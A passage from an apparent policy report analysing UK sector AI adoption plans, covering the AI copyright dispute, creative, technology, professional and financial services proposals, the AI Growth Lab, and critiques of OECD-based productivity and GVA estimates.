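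It may not last, because software companies are building AI into the programs that studios already use. Some firms adopt these features only to keep up with competitors. A studio that has promised a client not to use AI may have to check every update to its editing software.

The study explains firms' reasoning better than it measures how common that reasoning is. The researchers recruited firms through Creative UK's business programme and its trade body members, and they acknowledge that firms willing to spend two hours discussing AI may be more interested in it than most.

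#### The copyright dispute

Developers train generative models on enormous numbers of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. Rights holders want developers to get permission and pay, while many developers want a copyright exception that would let them train without a licence.

In December 2024 the government asked the public about four options for copyright law: leave it alone, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception for data mining (the computer analysis of large collections of material, including for AI training), or create an exception that let rights holders opt out. It preferred the last option, but most of the 11,520 responses rejected it, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The total is a poor guide to public opinion, since many people sent template letters. But creators thought opting out was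 impractical, and even some people in AI and research objected, because they thought the rule would still be stricter than those abroad.

When the government published that report on 18 March 2026, it said in the accompanying ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), that it "no longer has a preferred option". It had found little reliable evidence that changing the law would bring much AI investment to Britain, partly because developers can train their models in countries with looser rules. It decided to gather more evidence and leave the law unchanged for now.

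Twelve days earlier, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a House of Lords committee had called for a "licensing-first" approach, with no broad new copyright exception and a legal duty on developers to give detailed information about their training data. The government agreed that more transparency would help rights holders, but it chose to work on best practice before deciding whether to legislate. It also declined to intervene in the licensing market.

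The courts have not settled the matter either. In 2025, the picture agency Getty Images failed to persuade the High Court that the AI company Stability AI had infringed its copyright in Britain. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but it had dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial. The title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates that a ruling would leave a good deal unresolved.

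British law currently gives copyright to some works that a computer generates without a human author. In its March report, the government proposes to end this protection unless someone shows that it is useful, while keeping copyright for works that people make with AI's help. A company that let AI produce an entire illustration might then be unable to stop others from copying it. This would give studios a commercial reason to keep artists involved, which a voluntary augmentation-first statement would not.

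#### What happened to the four measures

Davies's framework depends on four measures that the government announced in March. None had produced a published result by 13 October, when Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to ministers asking for an update (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). The government had last described its progress in August, in reply to a petition (Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*).

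| Measure | Promise in March 2026 | Position by October |
|---|---|---|
| Digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or face) | A consultation in the summer | The summer had passed without one, and Dinenage asked for a new date |
| Labels for AI-generated content | A taskforce, with an interim report in the autumn | Work continuing in August; Dinenage asked how far the taskforce had got and whether the autumn date still held |
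| Creators' control over their work online, and transparency about training data | A review, with no date | Work continuing in August; Dinenage asked when the review would appear |
| Independent and smaller creative organisations | A working group on licensing, with no date | Government still setting it up in August |

The government did not supply the missing dates in its later reply to the Lords, which the committee published in May according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). The government promised the review of creators' control only "in due course". Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* pointed out that this gave no timeframe.

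Reorganisation in Whitehall probably did not help. The science and technology department made the March announcement, but a new business, innovation, science and trade department answered the petition in August. By September the AI minister was writing to MPs from the Cabinet Office (Narayan, 2026). Dinenage addressed her letter to the creative industries minister in the culture department, and first asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.

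#### How rights holders and unions responded

The British Copyright Council called Davies's plan "constructive and practical" and welcomed its augmentation-first approach, but objected that licensing, creators' control and enforcement "are not secondary matters to be resolved later". It argued that without them, confidence in AI would stay fragile, however good the guidance and training.

The council also lists "no new copyright exceptions" among the principles of the March report, which overstates the government's commitment. The government dropped its preference for one exception and promised to consider other approaches, so it could still propose an exception later.

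The council has a stronger case about the Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace for digitised cultural material that Davies hopes will supply AI developers with lawful data. The government has started a pilot with public institutions. The council worries that a state-backed marketplace might compete with rights holders who already sell licences, and it says that a pilot using only out-of-copyright works falls far short of real conditions. Such a pilot could test the website and the file formats, but not what a living photographer would charge or whether a developer would pay.

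Others want legal duties where the government has offered best practice. UK Music's *AI and copyright* calls for a law that would let rights holders identify individual works in training data, with penalties for developers that do not comply. The trade body also wants compulsory labels on wholly AI-generated content. Phelan's petition for a disclosure law gathered over 10,000 signatures, enough to oblige the government to reply. Ministers said they would consider such a duty if it proved workable and proportionate.

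For performers, digital replicas are the more urgent issue. Copyright can protect a recording of a song but generally not the singer's voice, so an AI imitation made without copying the recording may not infringe copyright. In *Beyond Copyright*, on the Musicians' Union site, Hayleigh Bosher explains why copyright may not be enough and how personality rights could help.

Equity, the performers' union, made the same demand in an open letter to Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, in November. The union wants everyone to have legal rights over their voice, likeness, mannerisms and movements (Megaphone UK, *Protect Performers*). More than 6,000 people had signed by the end of the month, including Cate Blanchett and Ian McKellen (Bryant, 2026, *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*). The letter is wrong to claim that no protections exist, since the government has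 identified some. But the government accepts that they leave gaps, and its delayed consultation is supposed to consider a new personality right.

techUK, the technology industry's trade body, considered all four measures important, but in *A reset not a retreat on AI copyright* it questioned whether the government would reach agreement more easily this time.

#### Can adoption go ahead first?

Davies says copyright issues "do not need to be fully resolved before adoption can happen", provided the direction of policy is clear enough to give businesses confidence.

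The first half of this is right for much of what studios do. Software that forecasts costs raises few copyright questions, and some creative uses are fairly safe too. When Revolution Software remastered its 1996 game *Broken Sword*, it used AI to sharpen thousands of its old character drawings, and its artists corrected the results by hand. Because the studio owned the drawings, it did not have to wait for a new law.

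But firms have already found most of these uses. The dispute matters most for generative tools in finished work, where studios are holding back. Davies's condition does not seem to be met there, because a government with no preferred option has not given businesses a clear direction. Firms can reasonably carry on with low-risk uses in the meantime, but guidance and grants alone are unlikely to take AI much further into the work that clients see.

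### Digital and technologies

Gallagher's sector covers six "frontier technologies", including AI, semiconductors and quantum technologies, along with a wider group of digital companies. It employed 1.33 million people in 2024 and produced £158 billion of GVA, about 6% of the UK total.

#### Why integration comes before adoption

Gallagher argues that Britain already has one of the highest AI adoption rates in Europe, but that its firms use AI less intensively than American ones. Like the government, she expects the main gains to come from integration, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies. With electricity, the usual example, factories gained fairly little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor, and much more once they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the building around the work.

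Software companies can run into the same limit. Suppose a change to a program takes ten working days: three to write the code, four to review it and three to test and release it. An AI assistant that halves the writing time saves a day and a half, or 15%. To save more, the company has to change how it reviews and tests code, which is harder than buying the assistant. It has to decide what AI may check, when a person must look, and who is responsible if something breaks.

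Gallagher found that companies in her sector can set up a chatbot or coding assistant quickly but struggle to make AI a dependable part of everyday work. Data is less of an obstacle than in other sectors because many of these firms already keep theirs in good order. Managers often lack the skills to choose a good use for AI and redesign a job around it. Some staff lost trust in AI after poor early experiences or exaggerated promises. Companies are also unsure how to audit an AI system's decisions or apply existing rules to it.

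The speed of AI progress is also a barrier. A firm may spend months building its work around one tool, only for a better one to appear, so it keeps experimenting instead of committing. This can be rational for each firm, and it is the only barrier on Gallagher's list that better AI could make worse. Firms can limit the risk by designing systems that let them change supplier, though that takes skill and money too.

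#### Collecting and spreading use cases

Two of the three actions that Gallagher proposes to lead herself are an Early Careers Jobs Alliance to redesign junior roles and a programme to find the most valuable uses of AI in the sector and help other firms copy them. The programme could include a library of case studies, networks in which firms learn from each other, demonstrations for SMEs, and advice that continues after an initial assessment of a firm's needs.

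techUK is helping with the library. Gallagher also wants to work with the UK Tech Cluster Group, a network of regional technology organisations, and to build on local schemes in Bristol, Sheffield, South Wales and Scotland. The regional groups could be the most useful partners, because small firms outside the big technology centres have the least access to experienced colleagues. She has some evidence that examples help, from a trial in which start-ups that received case studies found more uses for AI.

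The library's value will depend on what companies agree to put in it. A firm has little reason to publish a method that gives it an advantage, and even less to describe an expensive failure. Suppliers, however, are keen to publicise their successes. One of Gallagher's case studies describes how Quantexa, a data company, helped Vodafone combine its customer records. It calls the impact "practical and immediate" but gives no figures for cost or time saved. A reader deciding whether to do the same would want those figures and an account of what went wrong. Gallagher complains that firms lack standard ways to measure success, so the library would be a good place to require them.

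#### The AI Adoption Framework

Her remaining action is an AI Adoption Framework, a practical guide to using AI inside a business. It would help a company decide which tools staff may use, what data they may enter and how to check suppliers. For example, a programmer might want to paste a customer's error report into an outside chatbot. The company needs to know where the data would go, whether the supplier could train on it, and whether the customer's contract allows it to be shared. Without a rule, some programmers may share such reports every day while others refuse to use AI at all.

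The framework would also set out steps, drawn from real businesses, for moving from a trial to regular use. Gallagher wants it in modules, so that a firm with no AI policy or one with a hundred AI systems could use the parts it needs. She plans to design it with a group of leading technology companies and update it as practice changes. A separate playbook would help businesses in other sectors prepare their data.

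The guide is useful, if rather unexciting. The main danger is that it will go out of date, and Gallagher does not say who would maintain it after her term or who would pay. Leading companies may also underestimate how little time a ten-person firm has to read it. Davies's toolkit would cover many of the same questions about suppliers, confidential data and human checks, so it would make sense to write the common parts once.

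#### What Gallagher asks of the government

She mostly asks the government to go further with policies it already has. She considers the next 18 months particularly important because AI is improving so quickly.

Gallagher's most developed request is on AI assurance, which means testing a system and giving customers evidence that it works safely, fairly and as intended. She wants the government to strengthen the market for these services and make them easier for firms of all sizes to use. A small company selling AI to a hospital or bank could then show an independent assessment, so the buyer would not have to investigate the system from scratch.

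The value of an assessment depends on the assessor, though, and a company that pays for its own assessment may prefer a lenient assessor. The government set up an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium on the day the plan came out, to help turn assurance into a recognised profession. techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group, lists three tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills, and a study of the information that assessors need from their clients. Certification would come later, probably starting with AI auditors, and until then buyers will have no simple way to identify careful assessors.

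Gallagher welcomes the choice of Barnsley as the first "Tech Town" but wants many more, and she wants future AI summits to be held in the country's industrial heartlands. Moving a summit would be cheap, but it would help local firms less than lasting support from the regional groups she wants to work with.

She thinks many existing regulations work well. But firms struggle to apply some of them, such as data protection law, to new AI products. She asks regulators to work through these cases with companies, and she supports the government's plan to legislate for an AI Growth Lab. This is a moderate position for an industry representative. Clearer guidance would help careful firms most, since careless ones may already be going ahead without it.

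Her request on data is bolder but less specific. She wants the government to remove "unnecessary barriers" to using data for AI and to modernise the rules on access and sharing, with safeguards proportionate to the risk. She does not name any rule she would change. It is also unclear whether "data" includes copyright works. To an AI developer, a database of machine faults and a catalogue of songs are both data, but opening up the songs would restart the copyright argument that the government has just tried to calm.

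Gallagher also asks technology suppliers in her own industry to show which uses of AI are worthwhile, help customers put them into practice and be clearer about prices. Firms often cannot tell what an AI service will cost over several years, and suppliers could fix that without government action.

### How the two sectors' interests shape the plans

Both Champions want firms to learn from each other, and they want practical guides and better training. Their larger requests differ because AI affects their sectors' income in different ways. A technology company can gain from both using AI and selling it. An illustrator may work faster with AI but lose commissions to customers who use it themselves. Davies therefore starts with a promise about workers, while Gallagher starts with the gap between trying AI and using it well.

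Trust also means different things in the two sectors. Gallagher's companies mostly want to know whether a system is reliable and secure enough for important work. Creative firms also want to know whether the developer had the right to use its training material, so a film studio could reject a tool that passed every test of reliability.

The plans also differ on funding. Davies asks for grants and vouchers because the smallest firms in her sector have little time or cash to spare. Gallagher asks for no comparable grants, but wants the government to build up markets and remove uncertainty, which would help companies in her sector as buyers of AI and bring them more customers.

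The two sectors disagree most directly about training data. In the government's consultation, creative organisations supported compulsory transparency, while technology companies wanted high-level commitments led by industry. Developers would bear the cost of disclosure, and might then have to pay for licences. Davies leaves the dispute to the government's review, and Gallagher mentions intellectual property only as one of several areas where firms are unsure of the rules.

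The two sectors overlap more than the plans suggest, since official statistics count software companies in both. A games studio, for example, may employ artists who worry about AI and programmers who use it all day.

If an independent assessor could confirm what a developer had trained a model on, a studio could show the result to a nervous client, and British assurance firms could sell a new service. Neither Champion proposes this. It would also require developers, many of them abroad, to open their records, and they could refuse without a legal duty to do so.

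## The plans for professional and financial services

Law firms, accountants, consultants and banks give advice or look after other people's money, so a client who loses out through a mistake will want to know who is responsible. Rules and accountability therefore matter more in the plans for these sectors than in most of the others. Shaheen Sayed writes that staff in professional services have taken up AI faster than their employers have reorganised. Harriet Rees and Rohit Dhawan write that AI is already common in financial services and that firms want clearer guidance from regulators.

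### Professional and business services

Sayed's sector includes law, accountancy and management consultancy. It accounts for about 12% of the British economy and supports around 5 million jobs.

#### Why employees are ahead of their firms

*AI Adoption Plan* (Sayed, 2026) reports that 64% of the sector's workers use AI provided by their employer, compared with 38% nationally. But they mostly use it to do the same work more quickly. About 69% of firms have expanded their training in generative AI, while 70% report limited progress on redesigning how they work. Three-quarters are not ready with basics such as usable data and ways to monitor an AI system.

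Sayed thinks the main barrier is cultural. These firms sell human expertise, so AI can feel like a challenge to what makes a professional valuable. That is probably part of it, but hourly billing, which she does not mention, seems at least as important. Suppose an accountant charges £150 an hour and an AI tool cuts a ten-hour job to seven. The bill falls from £1,500 to £1,050. The firm gains only if it fills the spare three hours with other paid work or charges a fixed price. The accountant can start using the tool alone but needs the partners to change the prices.

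Some employees also use AI tools outside their firm's formal systems, which Sayed calls "shadow AI". This puts clients' data at risk, and the firm learns nothing from the time these employees save.

Sayed worries that firms are training people before the data and processes are ready. Staff may then lose interest, and the promised gains may never come. She also thinks leaders who expect AI to reduce employment have less reason to invest in retraining, or in the junior jobs where people learn the profession.

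#### The four priorities

Sayed's workplan for 2026–27 has four priorities: helping SMEs adopt AI, advising on regulation, promoting the sector abroad and producing a roadmap for growth.

She will work with government and industry to develop two tools for SMEs, based on what firms in the five regions tell her. One is a short security check for firms that are just starting to use AI. The other is a "digital twin", a model of the business that an owner can use to test how AI would affect productivity, staffing and finances before spending anything.

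The security check should be fairly easy to build. The digital twin is more ambitious, and its answers will depend on its assumptions. If a conveyancing firm spends £400,000 a year on wages, using AI to save 2% of staff time is worth £8,000 a year, while saving 10% is worth £40,000. A £15,000 system looks like a poor purchase at 2% but an excellent one at 10%, so the digital twin needs good evidence about what similar firms have achieved. Sayed's only case study is Vodafone's customer service chatbot, which is not much help to a small law firm.

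She will bring firms, regulators and government departments together to identify where new guidance or different rules would help, and then make recommendations to ministers. This is sensible, since a firm may blame a rule for a problem that a regulator could solve by explaining the rule. But she doesn't name any rule she wants to change. The exercise also matters more to solicitors than to management consultants, who have no regulator of their own.

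The international work centres on a trade mission to New York, where Sayed hopes to learn from local firms and promote British ones. The workplan lists Britain being "the world's most trusted adviser to global industry" among the mission's intended outputs, an ambitious goal for one trip.

Her roadmap will combine the results of the other work into recommendations for businesses and ministers, and she plans to present it at an event at the end of the year.

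#### The advisory AI Growth Lab

The government is already trying out a version of Sayed's regulatory conversations. On the day it published her plan, it launched the advisory AI Growth Lab, which helps firms understand how existing rules apply to new AI products, starting with legal services. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* lists four participating regulators: the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, the Legal Services Board and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

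Law firms, conveyancers and technology companies could apply from 3 August to 27 September. The Ministry of Justice planned to choose about a dozen ideas and work on them for around nine months (Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications*). Participation is free, but firms receive no money.

The Lab gives participants joint access to the regulators, which the Law Gazette describes as a "single front door". One example in the application pack is an AI tool that analyses the documents in a house sale. Its developer might ask whether the tool may process the seller's personal data, how to keep client documents confidential, and what a conveyancer must check before relying on the results. Different regulators handle those questions, so without the Lab the developer might get partial or conflicting answers.

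The answers do not protect the firm if something goes wrong. The UK government's *AI Growth Lab* rules out endorsement, letters of comfort and any "safe harbour" (a promise that regulators will not act against a firm that stays within agreed limits). A participant that breaks the law during the nine months is treated like any other firm.

The original idea was bolder than an advisory Lab. In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) asked for views on a sandbox that would modify rules so that companies could try products that current regulation obstructs. Suppose a rule required a qualified conveyancer to read every document in a sale, even after software had checked it. The advisory Lab could only explain the rule, but a sandbox with the power to modify rules could suspend it for a few firms, track how many mistakes reached customers, and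 stop the trial if there were too many. If the results were good, ministers could ask Parliament to change the rule for everyone.

Ministers need new legislation for that. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), published in July, says they will seek the powers in a Regulating for Growth Bill and lists the AI Growth Lab as one possible use. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, had promised legislation for the autumn (A&O Shearman's *Chancellor speech at the AI Adoption Summit* (2026)). In September her successor, John Healey, promised powers to help businesses test new technologies (HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026)).

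The advisory Lab was due to choose its participants by 30 October and start work on 2 November. There appears to be no public list of the chosen firms, so it is unclear whether the work began on time. The scheme is due to close on 30 July 2027.

Starting with advice is reasonable, because many firms probably misunderstand the existing rules and would gain from a clear answer. But the benefit will be small if only a dozen firms hear it. The regulators should publish their advice to participants, with commercial secrets removed, so that other firms can use it too.

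### Financial services

Rees and Dhawan found that financial firms generally like Britain's existing approach, in which regulators set broad principles for all technologies instead of special rules for AI. But they complain that the guidance is scattered and that the principles are hard to apply to particular AI systems.

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) contains the AI Champions' ten recommendations. The table groups them by who would have to take the lead.

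| Who leads | Recommendation | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Assess major AI and cloud suppliers with the regulators, and bring critical ones under supervision | High |
| Government | Persuade firms to commit to AI training through the Financial Services Skills Compact | High |
| Government | Explore an AI skills plan for the whole sector | High |
| Government | Make it easier for AI specialists and their families to get visas | Medium |
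| Regulators | Make expectations clearer and support easier to find | High |
| Regulators | Review the financial guidance that general-purpose chatbots give | High |
| Industry | Agree on wording that helps customers recognise regulated AI services | High |
| Industry | Share AI incidents and near misses without naming the firms | Medium |
| Industry | Set up a voluntary scheme for assessing outside suppliers' AI | Medium |
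| All three | Develop standards for payments that AI agents make | High |

Seven of the ten have high priority, so the ranking is of limited help in deciding what to do first.

#### Clearer guidance

Financial firms can answer to several regulators at once. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how they treat customers, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Information Commissioner's Office oversees their use of personal data. Rees and Dhawan want these bodies to jointly explain how their rules apply to common uses of AI. They suggest a support hub with a single information portal and access to supervisors who can discuss unusual cases.

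Small firms would probably gain most from the hub, because a large bank can pay lawyers to compare guidance from different regulators and already knows whom to call. The plan gives no estimate of how many supervisors the hub would need, and if firms faced a long queue, it would be little better than the sandboxes they already find hard to enter. In the meantime, the FCA has promised examples of good and poor practice by the end of 2026, according to PwC's *Transcript*.

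#### Chatbots that give financial advice

Only about 9% of British adults get regulated financial advice. Many others ask a general-purpose chatbot, which may give an answer that resembles personal advice though it is not authorised to give any. A bank that offered the same answer in its app would have to meet rules on suitability and could owe compensation if the advice was bad.

Rees and Dhawan want the FCA to examine how this affects customers and competition, and then work with the government on a response. The FCA's own Mills Review, published eight days before their plan, makes a similar recommendation. It found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, but few realise that the usual routes to compensation do not apply.

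The Champions call for a "level playing field", which the government could create either by imposing duties on chatbot companies or by making it easier for banks to offer AI guidance. Tighter rules might protect customers but leave people who cannot afford an adviser with nobody to ask. Looser rules would give them more choice but might expose them to more bad advice. Rees and Dhawan deliberately leave this decision to the government, a welcome restraint given that both work for banks that compete for these customers.

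Their shorter-term answer is a standard phrase that firms would use voluntarily to show that an AI service is regulated. This would cost little but probably offer weak protection. Customers would have to know the phrase and notice when it was missing, and providers of the unregulated chatbots that cause the worry would have no reason to point out that it was missing.

#### Dependence on a few suppliers

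Banks increasingly buy AI from outside suppliers, which provided 39% of the AI systems that financial firms reported in an October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, up from 17% in 2022 (Business Quarter). If many banks rely on the same cloud company or model, one failure could disrupt them all at once.

The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which allows the financial regulators to supervise the services it provides to the sector. Rees and Dhawan want the government and regulators to assess the main AI and cloud companies more quickly and designate them where appropriate. This seems one of their strongest recommendations, because the legal power already exists and no single bank can make a global cloud company reveal its weaknesses.

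Designation would not give the banks another supplier, though. The law firm CMS complained in *Goodbye Anthropic Road* (2026) that Britain has become "oddly dependent" on technology developed elsewhere. For wider government strategy, Rees and Dhawan suggest supporting domestic AI companies and making it easier to switch providers, but neither idea is among their ten recommendations.

Rees and Dhawan also want firms to stop repeating the same checks. Suppose 40 banks each spend 150 hours examining one supplier's model, or 6,000 hours in total. If an independent assessor spent 500 hours on the common questions and each bank then spent 50 hours on its own use of the model, the total would fall to 2,500 hours. But if the assessor missed a flaw, all 40 banks could miss it too. Rees and Dhawan would keep each bank responsible for its own risks, which reduces this danger only if banks don't rely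 on the assessor's certificate alone.

The proposed collection of incidents and near misses could help catch such flaws. A bank that noticed a model inventing account details could warn other banks without revealing its name. Firms would still have to report serious incidents to regulators.

#### Payments by AI agents

An AI agent can carry out tasks for a person, including making payments. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a return flight to Rome for less than £200, and it pays £190 to a fake travel site. The customer agreed to a purchase but never saw the site. The bank received a valid instruction, and the agent's developer never handled the money. Existing rules do not make it clear enough who should bear the loss.

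Rees and Dhawan want industry to develop standards and the government to change the law where necessary. The standards would cover liability and disputes, secure communication between machines, and "Know Your Agent" checks that confirm which agent is acting and for whom. They see a Treasury consultation on payment regulation as the chance to start. Liability should come first, because the company that has to pay for fraud has the strongest reason to prevent it.

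### An example: an AI system that decides on loans

Suppose a large bank buys an AI model to decide on personal loans. The bank's old system approved 6,000 of every 10,000 applicants, and 300 of those borrowers failed to repay. In a trial, the new model approves 6,500, of whom 260 fail to repay. But among the 1,000 self-employed applicants, approvals fall from 550 to 400, because the model treats an irregular income as a warning sign.

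Several existing rules apply:

- The FCA's Consumer Duty requires the bank to work towards good outcomes for retail customers. The bank therefore has to look beyond the average and find out whether the 150 extra refusals reflect a real risk of default.
- The PRA's Supervisory Statement 1/23 covers the risks that models create. A large bank has to keep a record of its models, have people who did not build or choose a model test it, and monitor it in use. Buying the model from a supplier does not remove these duties.
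- The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives responsible for particular parts of the business.
- Data protection law lets an applicant challenge an important decision that a machine made alone and ask a person to review it. Equality law could also apply if, for example, the refusals fell disproportionately on one ethnic group.

The bank is accountable to the customer and the regulators, even if the supplier's model caused the problem. The senior manager in charge of lending would have to show that he or she took reasonable steps to prevent harm. If the supplier will not explain how the model weighs income, firms are unsure whether testing the results is enough or the manager should refuse to use the model.

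Under the plan, regulators could use joint guidance to tell the manager what evidence about such a model is good enough. An independent assessment could confirm the supplier's security and general reliability, and reports of near misses might reveal that another lender had the same trouble with self-employed customers. The bank would still have to test the model on its own applicants, since a model can pass a general assessment but perform badly on a particular group.

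Much less would change for a self-employed applicant. The plan would not change who is accountable, and it gives rejected customers no new right to an explanation or an appeal. Any benefit would come indirectly, from banks understanding their duties better.

### What the government accepted

The government accepted only the recommendations addressed to it, and promised to work with regulators and industry on next steps. The law firm Stevens & Bolton wrongly reported that it had accepted all ten. The ones it did accept are fairly easy to accept, because the Treasury can "explore" a skills plan without ever producing one, and designate suppliers only "where appropriate".

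The work continued after the change of prime minister that month. Lucy Rigby, the Treasury minister responsible for the City, announced the Champions' reappointment in November at a techUK summit on AI sovereignty, alongside a wider funding package. The reappointments allow Rees and Dhawan to organise the voluntary schemes, but they cannot require a bank to report its near misses or a regulator to open a hub.

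### Consumer harm and financial stability

When the government appointed the champions in January, it asked them to help firms move quickly "while protecting consumers and financial stability" (UK government). The same month, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the government, the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose customers and the financial system to serious harm. The MPs worried about unexplained credit and insurance decisions, the exclusion of vulnerable customers, bad advice from chatbots, and reliance on a few technology companies.

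The plan is strongest on critical suppliers and chatbot advice. Like the committee, Rees and Dhawan want the government to use its power to designate critical AI and cloud suppliers. The Champions also take the risk of bad chatbot advice seriously, although a review will not protect anyone who acts on such advice before the review is finished.

The Champions say much less about customers whom a regulated bank treats unfairly. They expect AI to make services cheaper and more personal. It may well do so, but better information about each customer also helps lenders and insurers identify people they would rather not serve. Clearer guidance on the Consumer Duty could address this if regulators used it to say which differences between groups are unacceptable, but the Champions don't ask them to. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance on consumer protection and accountability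 by the end of 2026, whereas the Champions set no deadline for theirs.

On financial stability, the MPs asked the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. Such a test might model what would happen if a widely used model failed for two days, or if many trading systems reacted to the same false news by selling the same shares. Near-miss reports would not show this, because each firm sees only its own part of the problem and there may be no smaller incidents before a crisis of this kind. Rees and Dhawan suggest adding AI to existing exercises that cover finance, energy and telecoms together, but they list this among their broader ideas, and the government has accepted only the recommendations.

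## Economic projections of what adoption could add

The government's economic case for AI adoption relies mainly on one estimate from OECD economists. They estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of UK labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) over ten years. In its June response to the plans, the UK government equates this to an extra £55 billion to £140 billion of gross value added (GVA) by 2030. The top of the productivity range would be similar to what computers and the internet added each year in the United States during the 1990s boom.

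### How the OECD model works

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, multiply three numbers for each sector:

productivity gain = saving per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in the share of firms using AI

For sector j, the gain in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) is Gⱼ = μ × Eⱼ × ΔA.

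**Task exposure** is the share of a sector's tasks that AI could make substantially quicker. The economists use existing ratings of the tasks in a large American database of occupations. In finance, IT, publishing and professional services, 50% of tasks are exposed if firms use only the language models of 2023, and up to 80% if they add software built on them. In farming, mining and construction, the range is about 10% to 30%. The five most exposed sectors make up around 23% of the British economy but only about 15% of Germany's, Italy's or Japan's, which is one reason the UK estimate is high. Both ratings assume 2023 models. Today's models can do far more, so the figures are probably too low.

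Filippucci and colleagues use a **saving per task** of 30% everywhere. This is the average of the three most precise results among studies that found gains from about 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. They call the figure conservative, but a precise result can still come from a task that suits AI unusually well. They also treat time saved as a productivity gain, which is only right if workers use the time to produce something.

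The economists define adoption more strictly than most surveys do, as the share of firms that use AI in all their exposed tasks. They approximate it with regular use in core business functions, which is close to what the government calls deep adoption. They had no comparable British figure, so they estimated one from the country's skills, digital infrastructure and mix of industries. They then projected adoption to 2034 along an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Their slow scenario follows the spread of electricity, the medium one computers and the internet, and the rapid one mobile phones.

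The national gain is the sum of each sector's gain, weighted by its share of the economy: G = Σ wⱼ × Gⱼ. A sector that makes up 6% of GVA and gains 10% adds 0.6% to the national total. Labour productivity rises by more than this because firms also invest in more equipment. *Miracle or Myth?*, an earlier OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, estimated gains of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year in total factor productivity, which translated into 0.4 to 0.9 points in labour productivity.

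#### IT services as an example

IT services are the most exposed sector, with about 50% of tasks exposed to AI, or almost 80% with the extra software. The government reads the OECD's UK adoption rate as 5% in 2024, rising by 2034 to 30% in the slow scenario, 47% in the medium scenario or 60% in the rapid scenario. If IT firms adopted AI at the national rate, the medium scenario would give a gain of 10% over ten years. This multiplies a 30% gain on exposed tasks by the 80% of tasks exposed and the 42-percentage-point rise in adoption. The rapid scenario would give 13%, and the slow scenario, which leaves out the extra software, would give less than 4%.

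Gallagher quotes the OECD's figure for her sector as more than 10% with high adoption, almost double the median sector's. This fits the calculation, but the figure is a total for the decade, or about 1% a year.

Nationally, labour productivity rises over ten years by 13.5% in the rapid scenario and 4% in the slow one, a ratio of about 3.4. The gap has two causes. Adoption rises 2.2 times as much in the rapid scenario, and the remaining factor of about 1.5 comes from assuming that extra software lets AI help with more tasks.

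### How the government gets to £140 billion

The government explains the conversion in a method note, the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026). For the medium scenario it works like this:

1. Adoption grows by the same percentage every year, from 5% in 2024 to 47% in 2034. It reaches 19.2% in 2030.
2. That is 40.8% of the 2034 level.
3. An extra 0.97 points of growth a year compounds to 10.1% over ten years.
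4. By 2030 the economy has 40.8% of that gain, or 4.1%.
5. Officials forecast GVA of £2,840 billion in 2030, so the gain is £117 billion.

The second step divides all adoption in 2030 by all adoption in 2034, mistakenly counting the 5% of firms that already used AI at the start. For 2024, the same calculation produces a gain of about £28 billion before any new firm has adopted AI. The *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note*, from the consultancy BCG, describes a similar model that avoids this mistake by counting only adoption since the starting year. The last column of the table applies that correction to the government's figures.

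| Scenario | Adoption in 2034 | Extra productivity growth a year | Extra GVA in 2030, government method | Extra GVA in 2030, new adoption only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 0.39 points | £55 billion | £44 billion |
| Medium | 47% | 0.97 points | £117 billion | £97 billion |
| Rapid | 60% | 1.27 points | £140 billion | £120 billion |

The government's adoption curve is also simplified, which probably shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. An S-shaped curve between the same two points would have more firms using AI by 2030. The government describes its estimate as "highly uncertain", and the choice of scenario affects it much more than either simplification does.

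Reeves told the June summit that AI could add up to £140 billion to output by 2035, but the method note gives that figure for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would add 13.5% to GVA by 2034, which is over £380 billion even if the economy stopped growing in 2030. She either gave the wrong year or greatly understated the estimate.

### The manufacturing figure

When HVM Catapult announced Dungey's plan, it claimed that industrial AI could raise manufacturing productivity by 2.5% and add £5–6 billion of GVA a year. The arithmetic is right, since 2.5% of the sector's £234 billion is £5.9 billion. This would be a one-off, lasting increase in annual output, not a further £5.9 billion of growth each year.

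The origin of the 2.5% figure is unclear. The Catapult attributes it to "evidence" without naming a study. Dungey's published plan includes the £234 billion figure, but not the 2.5% or the £5–6 billion.

A 2.5% gain for manufacturing is plausible. With the OECD's 30% saving per task, it would require a fifth of manufacturing tasks to be exposed to AI if adoption rose as in the medium scenario, or a third in the slow scenario. But the OECD's exposure ratings cover language models, which help with documents and code. Dungey mostly wants factories to use AI to predict breakdowns and control quality, so the OECD model is a poor guide to the value of his plan.

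The Catapult's announcement also quotes the head of Siemens in the UK and Ireland, who says AI agents could raise productivity by up to 50% "in some cases". Siemens sells factory automation, and a supplier's best cases don't help much in estimating an average.

### Lower and higher estimates

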